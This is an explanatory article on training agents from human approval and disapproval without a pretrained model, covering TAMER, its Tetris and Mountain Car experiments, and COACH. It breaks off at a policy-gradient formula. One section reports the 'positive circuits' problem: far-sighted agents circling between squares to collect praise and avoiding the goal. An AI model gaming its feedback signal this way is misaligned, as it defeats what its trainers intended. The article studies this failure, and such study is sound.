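# Learning behaviour from human feedback without a pretrained generative model

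## Teaching an agent with approval and disapproval

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns how to behave from people's judgements of its behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann and Weng, 2023) defines the best-known branch by its lack of an engineered reward function, a formula written in advance that scores behaviour. Most people encounter the method through chatbots, which developers first train on a huge body of text and then adjust according to which answers people prefer. The method is older than chatbots, and was used early on to train programs that played games or controlled robots. Without this initial training, those programs began by acting more or less at random, and often had only a person's approval or disapproval to learn from.

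*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes an experiment at the University of Texas at Austin in which nine people trained programs to play Tetris, a puzzle game in which blocks fall onto a grid and full rows disappear. Each trainer watched a program play and pressed "p" after a move that looked good or "n" after one that looked bad. They could press a key several times to make the verdict stronger, or press nothing. The instructions warned against judging a move before it was complete, so each verdict applied to the previous piece. The program received these verdicts but never the game's score. Trainers practised for about ten minutes and then trained for about fifteen, and whoever trained the best player could choose between vodka and a dinner. Nobody told them how the program learned, and four of the nine had no background in computer science.

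### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the field that studies agents of this kind, the *state* is the situation the agent faces. In Tetris, this is the board and the falling piece. The *action* is what the agent does in that state. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), the program chooses a resting place for each piece from a list, instead of moving it left and right as a human player would. One observation and one action make a *step*. The *policy* is the rule, often a probability distribution, by which the agent picks an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy. A board of ten columns and twenty rows has 200 cells, each full or empty, so there are roughly 2²⁰⁰ possible boards. A trainer can comment on only a tiny fraction of them, so whatever the agent learns on one board has to carry over to others.

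A *reward function* assigns a number to each step. For Tetris, the obvious choice is the number of rows cleared. An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to maximise the *return*, the discounted sum of its rewards over time. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

A small grid world illustrates the remaining terms with numbers. It has four squares in a row, A, B, C and G. The agent moves one square left or right at each step, and a move left from A leaves it in A. Stepping into G gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight from A to G receives rewards of 0, 0 and 10, for a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

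The *value* V(s) of a state s is the agent's expected return from s if it follows its policy. The *action value* Q(s,a) is its expected return if it first takes action a and then follows the policy, so Q(s,a) is the expected value of r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state. The *advantage* is the difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* as the relative gain from an action over the average action in that state. For an agent that flips a coin at every step, these quantities are as follows.

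| Square | Value | Action value of left | Action value of right | Advantage of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.29 | 3.86 | 4.72 | +0.43 |
| B | 5.24 | 3.86 | 6.62 | +1.38 |
| C | 7.36 | 4.72 | 10.00 | +2.64 |

All of these depend on the policy. Once the agent always goes right, the value of B rises to 9. The action value of going right from B is also 9, so the advantage of going right is 0. Going right is as good as before, but it is no longer better than what the agent already does.

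The discount factor also matters, because an agent with γ = 0 is *myopic*: it considers only the next reward. In A and B that reward is 0 whichever way it moves, so it can't learn from the reward which way to go until it reaches C. The steps that brought it there deserve some of the credit for the reward of 10, and working out how much is one form of the *credit assignment* problem. A person watching the corridor doesn't have this difficulty, because anyone who can see G will approve of a step to the right from A straight away.

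### The task without its reward function

Knox and Stone consider a task of this kind without its reward function. They call this the Shaping problem, after the animal trainer's word for rewarding closer and closer approximations to a trick. An agent receives a sequence of states s₁, s₂, … and chooses an action in each. A trainer who understands some measure of performance watches and gives the agent "occasional positive and negative scalar reinforcement signals" h₁, h₂, …, which correlate with the trainer's assessment of the agent's recent actions. The problem is how the agent can learn the best policy by that measure. This setting is usually written MDP\R, meaning a Markov decision process (the standard mathematical form of a task with states, actions and rewards) without the reward function R. In the Tetris experiment, the measure was rows cleared. The experimenters told the trainers to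 aim for it and used it to grade the agents afterwards, but the agents did not use it to learn.

The statement requires only that the signals *correlate* with the trainer's assessment, which leaves their exact meaning open. Suppose the coin-flipping agent steps right from B and the trainer presses "p". The press might stand for the immediate reward, which is 0, the action value, 6.62, or the advantage, +1.38. For a step left, these quantities are 0, 3.86 and −1.38. A trainer who presses "n" for the step left is evidently not reporting the immediate reward, which is the same in both directions. The action value is positive in both directions, so it fits only if the trainer compares it with some private baseline. The advantage has the right signs, but it shrinks to zero as the agent improves, while a trainer may well keep pressing "p". Zhang and colleagues list interpreting the signal correctly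 among the main challenges of the field, and they observe that each interpretation leads to a different learning method.

A person who knows a task has richer ways to teach it than pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, distinguish showing the agent what to do, telling it, and shaping it with positive and negative signals. In showing, or learning from demonstration, the person performs the task, perhaps by remote control, and the agent either copies the recorded actions or infers a reward function from them. This needs someone who can do the task, which can be difficult. Many robots have more moving parts than a simple interface can handle, and flying a simulated helicopter takes an expert. Zhang and colleagues compare the trainer to a sports coach, whose comments help an athlete even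 though the coach could not match the performance. In an earlier survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) say that a trainer giving feedback must judge behaviour accurately but need not be an expert at producing it.

Advice takes the form of a rule that specifies which action to take under a given condition. In 2009 many advice-taking systems needed the rule in a scripting or programming language, because no program could follow ordinary language outside a narrow domain. Language models have since removed much of that obstacle. But a trainer still often sees that a move went badly without being able to say why, and so has no rule to give.

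A designer can also keep the task's own reward function and add the human signal to it. Reinforcement-learning researchers often use the word "shaping" for this narrower practice. Someone must be able to write the reward function, and Knox and Stone (2008) give two cases where that is hard. A reward function for driving has to trade off staying on the road, avoiding obstacles and keeping up speed. When an agent serves a particular person, the correct behaviour may depend on that person's preferences. In the 2009 paper, Knox and Stone had another reason to leave out the task reward, even for Tetris, where they had one. They wanted the trainer to have full control over what the agent learned.

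The other motive was to reduce the number of attempts an agent needs in order to learn. An agent that learns by trial and error alone may need hundreds or hundreds of thousands of attempts, and a robotic car cannot attempt a mountain road a thousand times. Knox and colleagues point out that faster computers do not help much, because a robot that acts ten times a second needs about 17 minutes to gather ten thousand samples, however fast its processor is.

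People had trained machines by reward before Knox and Stone introduced TAMER in 2008. In clicker training, an animal learns to associate a clicking sound with a reward, after which the click itself serves as one. In 2002 Kaplan and colleagues tried this on a robotic dog and Blumberg and colleagues on a simulated one, though Knox and Stone note that neither group explicitly measured its dog's performance. Cobot, a program in an online text world, fed people's rewards into a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, as did a learner in a virtual kitchen. TAMER is an agent that learns to predict the trainer's signal and picks the action it predicts will get the best one.

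### Starting from existing behaviour

The Tetris agent started with no meaningful behaviour. If it was not doing something the trainers wanted, their instructions advised them to give mostly negative feedback until the desired action appeared, and then to reward it heavily. They had to wait for the action because they could only approve of moves the agent actually made.

A *behavioural prior* can shorten the wait for useful behaviour. It is a generative model of actions or text, meaning one that produces new samples resembling its data. Developers fit it to existing behaviour before any feedback arrives, and the policy starts from it. In *Parrot*, Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020) built one for a robot arm from successful trials on many earlier tasks, with no record of the rewards. Their model turns the current camera image and a vector of random noise into an action. Given random noise, the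 arm tends to do something meaningful with one of the objects in front of it, whereas an untrained policy would flail. On a new task, the learner chooses the noise vector and the model supplies the action. The prior makes useful behaviour more likely without ruling out any action, because the mapping is invertible and every action therefore has a noise vector that produces it.

In a longer corridor, with the goal twenty steps to the right, an agent that flips a coin at each step walks straight there about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). A policy that starts from a model fitted to people who go right nine times out of ten does so in about 12 per cent of attempts, so a trainer will have something to praise within minutes. *Coverage* is the probability that the starting policy gives to the behaviour the trainer wants. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020)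 describes this effect as a restriction on the trajectories that the learner has to search. But if the goal lies twenty steps to the left, the same starting policy walks straight there only once in 10²⁰ attempts, far less often than the coin-flipping agent. *SFP* (2022) reports a related failure, in which the performance of behavioural priors drops sharply in states unlike those in their training data.

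A behavioural prior differs from a *pretrained encoder*, which is a network trained beforehand to compress observations. *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a typical encoder. It freezes the weights of ResNet, an off-the-shelf image network, and passes the network's compact description of each image to an untrained policy. In the corridor, an encoder would help the agent recognise square B in a photograph, and a behavioural prior would also represent the fact that people in B usually go right. As Singh and colleagues say, their prior has to represent the relation between inputs and outputs as well as the inputs.

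*Task-Induced Representation Learning* (2022) compared agents that inherited a way of representing observations with agents that inherited a whole policy. The inherited policies did poorly in most environments because the new tasks called for quite different behaviour, but the inherited representations still helped. An agent with a pretrained encoder and no behavioural prior starts by acting at random, so it still learns *from scratch* in the sense that matters for human feedback. A pretrained language model is harder to classify because the same network supplies both a representation of text and a tendency to produce it.

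Language models also combine behavioural priors with human preferences, on a large scale and in two stages. Developers first train a generative model to predict what comes next in existing text, and then steer it with preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard way to do this steering, which OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT. The model imitates roughly ten thousand examples to learn to answer questions instead of merely continuing the text. People then compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns from their choices to score new ones. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that score higher, usually with a penalty that keeps it close to where it started.

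Lambert compares this with standard reinforcement learning, where the policy starts from random settings, and concludes that effective training on human feedback needs a strong starting point. The researcher Shunyu Yao makes a broader claim in the essay *The Second Half*. Yao writes that OpenAI's earlier agents learned to play the video game Dota and control a robotic hand, but came nowhere near using a computer or browsing the web because they lacked priors from language pretraining.

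That may be right, but the recipe changed more than the starting point. In Lambert's own comparison, a chatbot's whole answer usually counts as a single action and does not determine the next prompt. This mostly removes the long chain of steps that makes credit assignment hard in Tetris or in the corridor, so the recipe's success alone cannot show that the prior was responsible.

The older methods had no pretrained model, so their limits can help explain why the two-stage recipe worked. If they stalled because good behaviour rarely occurred for trainers to approve, a pretrained model is the obvious remedy. But if they stalled because the algorithms misread what trainers meant by a key press, or because people got tired of pressing, a better starting policy would leave part of the problem unsolved.

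## Feedback as a label on an action: TAMER

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) assumes that a trainer who understands the task and pays attention has considered where a move will lead before judging it. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with checkers, where a program that learns by trial and error typically gets no reward until the game ends. A human trainer can punish a weak move immediately, even if it loses no pieces at the time, because the trainer knows it will lead to trouble.

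If this assumption holds, each signal is a label on a recent action, and the agent faces a *supervised learning* problem, in which it fits a function to examples with known answers. Each example is a state and an action, and the answer is the trainer's signal. TAMER models the trainer as having a function H(s,a) in mind, which gives their feedback for action a in state s. The agent learns an estimate of this function, the *feedback model* Ĥ(s,a). Since the answers are numbers, this is *regression*, which is much easier and better understood than reinforcement learning. In 2009 Knox and colleagues presented the assumption as a conjecture that they had not tested.

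Only the trainer's signals make one behaviour better than another for the agent, so the same program can learn opposite behaviours. In *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) describe a robot, Nexi, that people could teach either to follow them or to keep away.

### The algorithm

The general version of TAMER that Knox and Stone published in 2009 repeats the following loop, once per step.

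1. Add up the trainer's key presses since the previous step, counting approval as positive and disapproval as negative. Call the total h.
2. If h is not zero, subtract the signal that the model predicted for the previous action. The difference, h − Ĥ(s,a), is the error.
3. Adjust the model to make that error smaller.
4. Observe the new state and predict the signal for every available action.
5. Take the action with the highest prediction, and wait for the next step.

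When h is zero, the agent skips the second and third steps and does not update the model. The trainer may have looked away, or may have stopped giving feedback because the agent already behaves well, so TAMER treats a zero as missing information.

The 2009 experiments used a linear model. The program describes each state and action with a list of numbers called *features* (f₁, f₂, …) and predicts the weighted sum w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …. All the weights start at zero. After a signal, each weight wᵢ changes by α × error × fᵢ, where α is a small constant called the *step size*.

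Suppose that in the corridor from the previous section, each combination of square and direction has its own weight, and α = 0.2. The agent stands in B, both predictions are 0, and it happens to step left. The trainer presses "n", so h = −1, the error is −1, and the weight for going left from B falls to −0.2. The next time the agent is in B, it goes right, because 0 is more than −0.2. The trainer presses "p" and the weight for going right rises to 0.2. After another "p" on the next visit, the error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the weight rises to 0.36.

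The prediction is still far from the trainer's signal of 1, but this does no harm because an agent that always takes the action with the highest prediction only needs Ĥ to rank the actions in each state in the same order as H. This is one reason TAMER can learn a usable policy from few signals.

The agent in this example also tried a new action without any instruction to explore. Reinforcement learners usually take some random actions to discover better ones. Knox and Stone found that TAMER did not need them in the tasks they tried, because a good trainer punishes a bad action until the agent predicts better feedback for some alternative, which it then tries. They noted an exception for actions that the trainer does not know about or cannot evaluate.

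TAMER is close enough to ordinary reinforcement learning that Knox and Stone also published instructions for converting Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns action values from rewards, into TAMER. The programmer replaces the task's reward with the trainer's signal, makes the agent always choose the action with the highest prediction, and skips the update when the trainer is silent. The programmer also sets the discount factor to 0 and removes the mechanism that passes credit back to earlier steps, so that the agent doesn't take later rewards into account. Knox and Stone also suggest considering a lower step size, of 0.01 or less.

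### Dividing a signal among recent steps

In the Tetris experiment, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so the program could apply each of the trainer's signals to the previous piece. The signal for a placement arrives after the agent has chosen the next one, so the agent can repeat a mistake once before the trainer's disapproval has any effect.

Many tasks move too quickly for this. In Mountain Car, the other task that Knox and Stone used, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, and by the time a trainer has seen an action and pressed a key, several more have gone by. TAMER handles this by assuming that each signal refers to one particular step and treating the trainer's reaction time as random. Let f(x) be the probability density of a delay of x seconds. If a step began tᵢ seconds before the signal and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, its share of the credit is

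cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ.

Each step's share is the probability that the trainer was responding to that step. The shares add up to 1 because each signal is assumed to have exactly one target.

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone made every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds equally likely. The range is 0.4 seconds wide, so a step's credit is the length of its overlap with the range, divided by 0.4. If the signal arrives just as a step ends, the last four steps receive these shares:

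| Step | Seconds before the signal | Overlap with 0.2–0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0–0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| One earlier | 0.15–0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Two earlier | 0.30–0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Three earlier | 0.45–0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The newest step gets no credit because studies of human response times suggest that nobody reacts in under 0.2 seconds. The agent then takes the credit-weighted average of the four steps' features, predicts the signal from it, and updates the weights as before.

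Knox and Stone acknowledge that a signal will sometimes refer to more than one step, but they expect little harm from this because the credit is spread out anyway. However, spreading the credit can reinforce the wrong action when the agent has just changed what it is doing. Suppose the car accelerated left for two steps and then right for two, and the trainer presses "p" to approve of the switch. In a simplified model with one weight for each direction, both starting at 0, the averaged features are 0.75 for left and 0.25 for right. With α = 0.2, the weight for left rises by 0.15 and the weight for right by only 0.05, so the signal mostly reinforces the action that came before the switch. If the trainer keeps pressing while the car continues to accelerate right, the window soon contains only acceleration to the right, and the later signals correct the mistake.

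A later version of TAMER treats silence as neutral feedback. In the grid-world experiments in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), the agent credits each step with a share of every signal that might refer to it. Once the step is too old to receive any more, it becomes a training example labelled with its total, which is 0 if it received nothing. In the corridor with α = 0.2, the prediction for an action would fall from 1 to about 0.33 after five visits without feedback. Trainers who go quiet because they are satisfied would slowly erase what they had taught, although the agent would keep choosing the action as long as its prediction stayed above the others.

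### Tetris and Mountain Car

Each of the nine Tetris trainers practised on two agents and then trained a third, which provided the results. By their third game, these final agents cleared an average of 65.89 rows. Knox and Stone compared this with other researchers' published figures for programs that learn Tetris from the game's score.

| Method | Rows cleared at game 3 | Rows cleared at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
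|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The early lead is large. The last three programs in the table did not improve for at least a hundred games, and Knox and Stone's attempt with Sarsa(λ) reached only about 30 rows after hundreds of games. The closest competitor was an earlier form of the relational learner, which cleared about 42 rows in its third game. Its developers rejected it because it had begun to unlearn by the fifth game and eventually played worse than a random player.

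Counting games makes this comparison uneven because games differ in length. A piece has four blocks and a row has ten, so clearing 66 rows takes at least 165 pieces, while a game with no cleared rows ends within 50. TAMER's third game therefore gave it more than three times as many moves to learn from as a beginner's game. This narrows the gap but hardly closes it, since the other programs needed hundreds or thousands of games.

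TAMER's speed also came partly from earlier work by other researchers. Knox and Stone described the board with 22 features that Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis had used for Tetris in the 1990s. They include the height of each of the ten columns, the height of the tallest column, the nine differences in height between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes, meaning empty cells with a block somewhere above them. For every legal placement, the program works out how the board would look after the piece has landed and any full rows have disappeared, and it feeds the changes in the 22 features to the model. The program therefore started with the rules for how pieces land and rows clear, and with a description of the board in terms that matter to a good player.

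Because of these features, 15 minutes of key presses could be enough to train an agent on a game with about 2²⁰⁰ possible boards. If a trainer presses "n" after a placement that creates a hole, the weight on holes falls, and the agent becomes less likely to create holes on any board. Deep TAMER later learned from the screen instead of from hand-built features.

The hand-designed features are prior knowledge, but they are not a behavioural prior. They represent holes without marking them as good or bad, and the untrained agent, with all its weights at zero, placed pieces at random. The features fill the role of a pretrained encoder, so the agent still learned its behaviour from scratch. They also cannot explain all of TAMER's lead. Policy iteration and the cross-entropy method used a linear combination of the same features and learned nothing in their first hundred games, so the human signals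 must have made a difference in that period.

The same comparison makes the plateau harder to explain, because it shows that the features allow far better play than the trainers achieved. The cross-entropy method searches directly for weights that score well, and it found weights on these features that clear hundreds of thousands of rows, more than 5,000 times as many as TAMER. Knox and Stone suspected the learning rule, because small updates with a constant step size had repeatedly failed in other Tetris programs. They also suggested that a linear function of these features might be able to express an excellent policy but not a person's feedback.

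The trainers may have contributed as well. Most of them stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game and said they did not think they could make the agent play any better. Total feedback rose until the third game and then fell steeply, although the games lasted about as long as before. The experiment cannot show whether the agent stopped improving because it could not learn more or because the trainers had run out of things to teach it.

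In Mountain Car, a simulated car sits in a valley between two hills, and its engine is too weak to climb out directly. It has to roll back and forth to build up enough momentum to reach a marker at the top of the right-hand hill. At each step it can accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither. The state is only two numbers, so the task is much simpler than Tetris, but it moves quickly, so learning it depends on the delay model.

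Nineteen people each trained three agents for up to twenty trips to the goal, and Knox and Stone counted only the second and third agents each person trained. They compared these with two Sarsa(λ) agents that used the same kind of linear model. They tuned one for the best total over its first three trips and the other for the best total over its first twenty, adjusting one parameter at a time for at least fifty rounds.

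On average, the TAMER agents did better throughout than the Sarsa agent tuned for three trips. They also beat the Sarsa agent tuned for twenty trips over the first five trips, then performed about as well as it did. The five best trainers' agents consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while the five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the one tuned for twenty trips. The four trainers without a computer-science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better.

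The comparison favours Sarsa in one respect, because Knox and Stone did not count the many trial runs used to tune it. But the trainers also had a practice run, and those who were students or researchers in artificial intelligence had written instructions to drive the car themselves first until they had a clear idea of a nearly optimal strategy. Knox and Stone concluded that TAMER reaches a good policy sooner, but that a well-tuned reinforcement learner does better in the end if it can make many more attempts.

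### Praise loops and the case for myopia

TAMER is myopic partly because it assumes that the trainer's feedback already takes the future into account. If so, the agent gains nothing by adding up future feedback.

Adding up the feedback can also do harm. Suppose a trainer in the corridor presses "p" twice for every step to the right and "n" once for every step to the left. A myopic agent in C compares 2 with −1 and steps into G. An agent with γ = 0.9 also considers what it could collect by moving repeatedly from C to B and back. Each round trip earns −1 + 2 = 1. The discounted value of starting this loop from C is about 4.2, while stepping into G earns 2 and ends the episode, so the agent stays out of the goal to collect more praise. The same happens for any γ above about 0.82. When γ = 1, the loop has infinite value, so no finite reward for reaching the goal could exceed it.

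Knox and Stone named this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). It arises whenever a sequence of actions leads back to where it started and brings more approval than disapproval along the way. Such loops are likely because people tend to praise more than they punish. Of the 46 trainers whose records Knox and Stone examined, 45 gave more positive than negative feedback, and one gave equal amounts. Nineteen of the trainers came from the Mountain Car experiment, and the other 27 had trained Tetris agents in an experiment from *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012). Eight of the Tetris agents cleared fewer than ten rows per game, but their trainers still gave more praise than criticism.

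Other researchers had already avoided the problem, apparently without noticing. Reinforcement learners with a programmed reward function rarely use a discount factor below 0.9, but most of the earlier projects that learned from human signals had used values between 0.7 and 0.9. One had used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13 per cent of an immediate one.

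Knox and Stone first tested the idea with the feedback models that the 19 Mountain Car trainers had already produced. They froze each model and gave it to a reinforcement learner as its reward function. They repeated this for 15 discount factors, with 4,000 episodes of learning for each. With γ = 1, the car failed to reach the goal within the 400-step limit under all 19 models, which is the worst possible performance. With γ = 0.99, it failed under 18 of them. Yet for every model the learner collected more predicted approval per episode with γ = 1 than with γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched the behaviour that five of the models produced, and in each case the car repeatedly cycled through much the same states.

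These trainers had taught a myopic agent, so they may have become used to rewarding each immediate action. People who taught a far-sighted agent might give different feedback and avoid the problem. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment with 42 people recruited online. Each person trained an agent that used one of five discount factors from the start. The agent was a robot frog in a maze of 30 squares, and the shortest route to its water took 19 steps.

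VI-TAMER combined TAMER's feedback model with a planning algorithm to make sure that the agent really pursued its objective. The program had the layout of the maze and recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step. The more weight the agent gave to the future (the higher its γ), the less often it reached the water. The difference was statistically significant between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9, and much clearer between γ = 0 and γ = 1.

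The trainers did adapt their feedback to γ, but not enough to prevent the problem. With γ = 0, all of them gave mostly positive feedback, while with γ = 0.99 or 1 most gave mostly negative feedback. One trainer with γ = 0.9 complained that the robot hardly responded to reward and that only punishment worked. Still, 35 of the 42 resulting feedback models contained at least one loop with a positive total, including half of the models from trainers who had mostly punished. An agent that maximised the undiscounted sum of feedback would have avoided the water in all 35 cases.

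### When a far-sighted agent can learn from people

The praise loop in the corridor depends on the episode ending at G, where the praise stops. Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, removed this ending by returning the agent to the start whenever it reached the goal, so that from the agent's point of view the task never ended. In the corridor, this makes going right the best policy for any γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that keeps walking right earns 2 at every step forever, which is worth 20, while turning back from C is worth 17.

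The change worked in the maze. With 107 trainers, the agents did about equally well for every discount factor below 1. The group with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success, but its lead over the other groups below 1 was not significant. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful non-myopic learning from human feedback.

The far-sighted agents also adapted better than the myopic ones when the task changed. Knox and Stone took the agents that had mastered the maze and blocked the best route two squares before the goal. Of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99, nine found another way to the goal within 100 steps. Only one of the 14 with γ = 0.9 did, and none with a smaller discount factor. In a separate test, Knox and Stone started the agents from each of ten squares off the usual route, and 18 of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 reached the goal from all ten.

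A myopic agent learns which actions its trainer liked, but not what those actions were meant to achieve. If circumstances change, the trainer has to label the new actions. Knox, Stone and Breazeal therefore say that the trainer has to micromanage a myopic agent.

This success depended on the program having a complete map of the maze, and on the maze being small enough to recalculate every square many times per step. No program can do that for Tetris, and practical algorithms for large tasks do most of their computation on states near the agent's current position. When Knox and Stone changed their program to work this way, the median number of steps before the agent first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250, even though the task had no ending. They suspect that praise was again responsible. All squares start with a value of 0 and feedback is mostly positive, so visited squares look better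 than unvisited ones. The agent keeps returning to them and never gets near the goal, where the trainer could show it something better.

When only reaching the goal ends an episode, a trainer can succeed by punishing everything, because the agent hurries to the goal to escape further punishment. Knox and Stone then added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. An agent that is only punished now does best by jumping into the pit, which ends the episode sooner. The version with no episode endings and full recalculation again performed best.

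But among the agents whose episodes ended at the pit or the water, the one with the weaker planner reached the water more reliably than the one with the stronger planner. Knox and Stone suspect this was because the weaker planner was worse at finding praise loops. If so, better optimisation made the results worse because the objective was wrong.

In 2014 they recommended that practical systems learn myopically and that researchers aim for far-sighted learning in tasks that don't end. The case for myopia therefore rests partly on convenience, because myopic learning suits how people give feedback and the algorithms available for large tasks. But it leaves the agent dependent on a trainer who knows what to approve.

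### What the trainer does not know

TAMER's premise is most plausible when the trainer can see what the agent did and already knows what it will lead to. Both 2009 tasks suited this premise. A Tetris board shows the result of a placement at once, and the Mountain Car trainers who followed the written instructions had practised driving the car. Knox and Stone left tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results for future work.

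In Mountain Car, the delay model assigns feedback only to the previous 0.6 seconds, which covers four steps. If the agent makes a bad choice whose effect becomes visible three seconds later, and the trainer presses "n" only then, the choice is 20 steps in the past and receives no blame. The four most recent steps receive all of it, and the agent learns to avoid whatever it was doing when the effect appeared. Extending the window to three seconds would include the bad choice but spread the blame over about twenty other steps as well, which is the ordinary credit assignment problem that TAMER was supposed to avoid.

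A trainer who recognises a bad choice when it happens can punish it immediately, however late its effects arrive. TAMER depends on the trainer's ability to foresee consequences, because the algorithm has no other source of information about the future. A long delay is a problem mainly because it makes the consequences harder to foresee. An experienced checkers player can criticise a move twenty turns before it loses the game, while a beginner might have nothing useful to say about it.

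Actions that the trainer has never considered cause a different problem. In the corridor example, the agent kept going right because the prediction for that action had risen to 0.36. If there were a hidden shortcut with a prediction of 0, the agent would never try it, and a trainer who did not know about it would have no reason to punish the agent for taking the usual route. Occasional random actions would uncover the shortcut, but they help only if the trainer can recognise a good action when it occurs. A reinforcement learner with access to the task's own reward would learn from the faster arrival even if nobody understood why the shortcut worked. This may partly explain why programs that learned from the score performed so much better than TAMER in Tetris, although Knox and Stone's technical explanations would fit the results equally well.

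A trainer may settle for less even when they know of something better. Knox and colleagues observed that trainers usually accept any policy they consider good enough, and may accept a wider range if they get bored. The instructions for Mountain Car warned about this, telling trainers that it was not enough just to get the car to the goal. A satisfied trainer's feedback is sincere, but it does not distinguish an adequate action from the best one.

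The premise also requires the labels to stay reasonably constant, but people's standards tend to rise. Knox and Stone expected trainers to demand more for the same praise as the agent improved, so they weighted recent signals more heavily to let the model follow the change. This treats the trainer's standards as drifting over time. But if a trainer praises a step to the right when the agent usually goes left, and says nothing about the same step once the agent always goes right, the feedback depends on what the agent was already doing. H(s,a) cannot represent that difference because its only inputs are the state and the action.

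## Feedback as a judgement of improvement: COACH

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether people judge an action on its own or against what the learner usually does. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, to train a virtual dog on a grid. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on any green ones. After every step, the trainer set a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, with doing nothing in the middle.

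The researchers told each trainer that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them what this looked like. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog actually followed a script and learned nothing. It behaved as described for two walks, then took the alright route on the third, whatever the trainer had been told. Every trainer therefore saw the same action in the same state on the first step of the third walk.

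| Behaviour on the first two walks | Mean feedback on that step | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a dog perform badly tended to praise the step, and the others tended to criticise it. The first group differed significantly from each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Feedback varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of more than 20 points.

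These results contradict TAMER's assumption that a trainer's feedback is a function H(s,a) of the state and action alone. Letting H drift over time would not explain them, because all three groups gave feedback at the same point in training. But the results are consistent with the rest of TAMER's premise, that trainers consider where an action will lead. The dog's first step touched neither a green square nor the goal, so people who praised or criticised it were presumably thinking about what would follow, but they judged this against the dog's earlier behaviour.

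### The advantage as a model of praise

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage, which depends on what the agent's current policy would usually do. This would explain why trainers in several earlier studies gave less feedback as their agents learned. In the corridor, the advantage of stepping right from B falls from 1.38 to 0 as the agent goes from flipping a coin to always going right. Fatigue could also reduce praise, but it can't explain why equally experienced trainers disagreed about whether the dog's step was good or bad.

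The advantage of an action can also change sign. Suppose a state offers three actions with action values of 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about 5 while the agent almost always takes the worst action, but about −5 once the agent almost always takes the best one. A trainer who follows this pattern can praise the middle action at first and criticise it later, which guides the agent towards better actions long before it finds the best one. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers learn to do this deliberately, and also learn to give larger rewards for larger improvements and to reduce the rewards gradually.

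The dog experiment supports this model only in part. When an alright dog repeats its usual first step, it does exactly as well as before, so the advantage is 0. Trainers gave that step an average of −18.3, clearly below zero. They were, if anything, harsher than the people who watched a good dog get worse. This may be because the scripted dog had already ignored their criticism of the detour on two walks. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that feedback depends on the policy than that it matches the advantage in particular. It also drew attention to the comparison by telling trainers how good the dog was beforehand.

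### Replacing the critic with a person

If human feedback does estimate the advantage, it can take over a job that a program does in a common family of reinforcement learners. An *actor-critic* algorithm has two components. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of each state. After each step, the critic calculates the *temporal-difference error*,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which measures how much better the step turned out than expected. For a step right from B by the coin-flipping agent, this is 0 + 0.9 × 7.36 − 5.24 = 1.38, the same as the advantage. In general, if the critic's values are correct, the average temporal-difference error for an action equals its advantage. The algorithm uses this number to make the action more or less likely.

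MacGlashan and colleagues replaced the critic with the trainer's signal and called the result COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. The agent does not need a reward function or a value estimate, because the trainer supplies the only number the actor requires.

The justification comes from a standard result about *policy gradients*. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy π, and let ρ be the expected return. The direction in which a small change to θ raises ρ fastest is

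∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s,a) Q(s,a),

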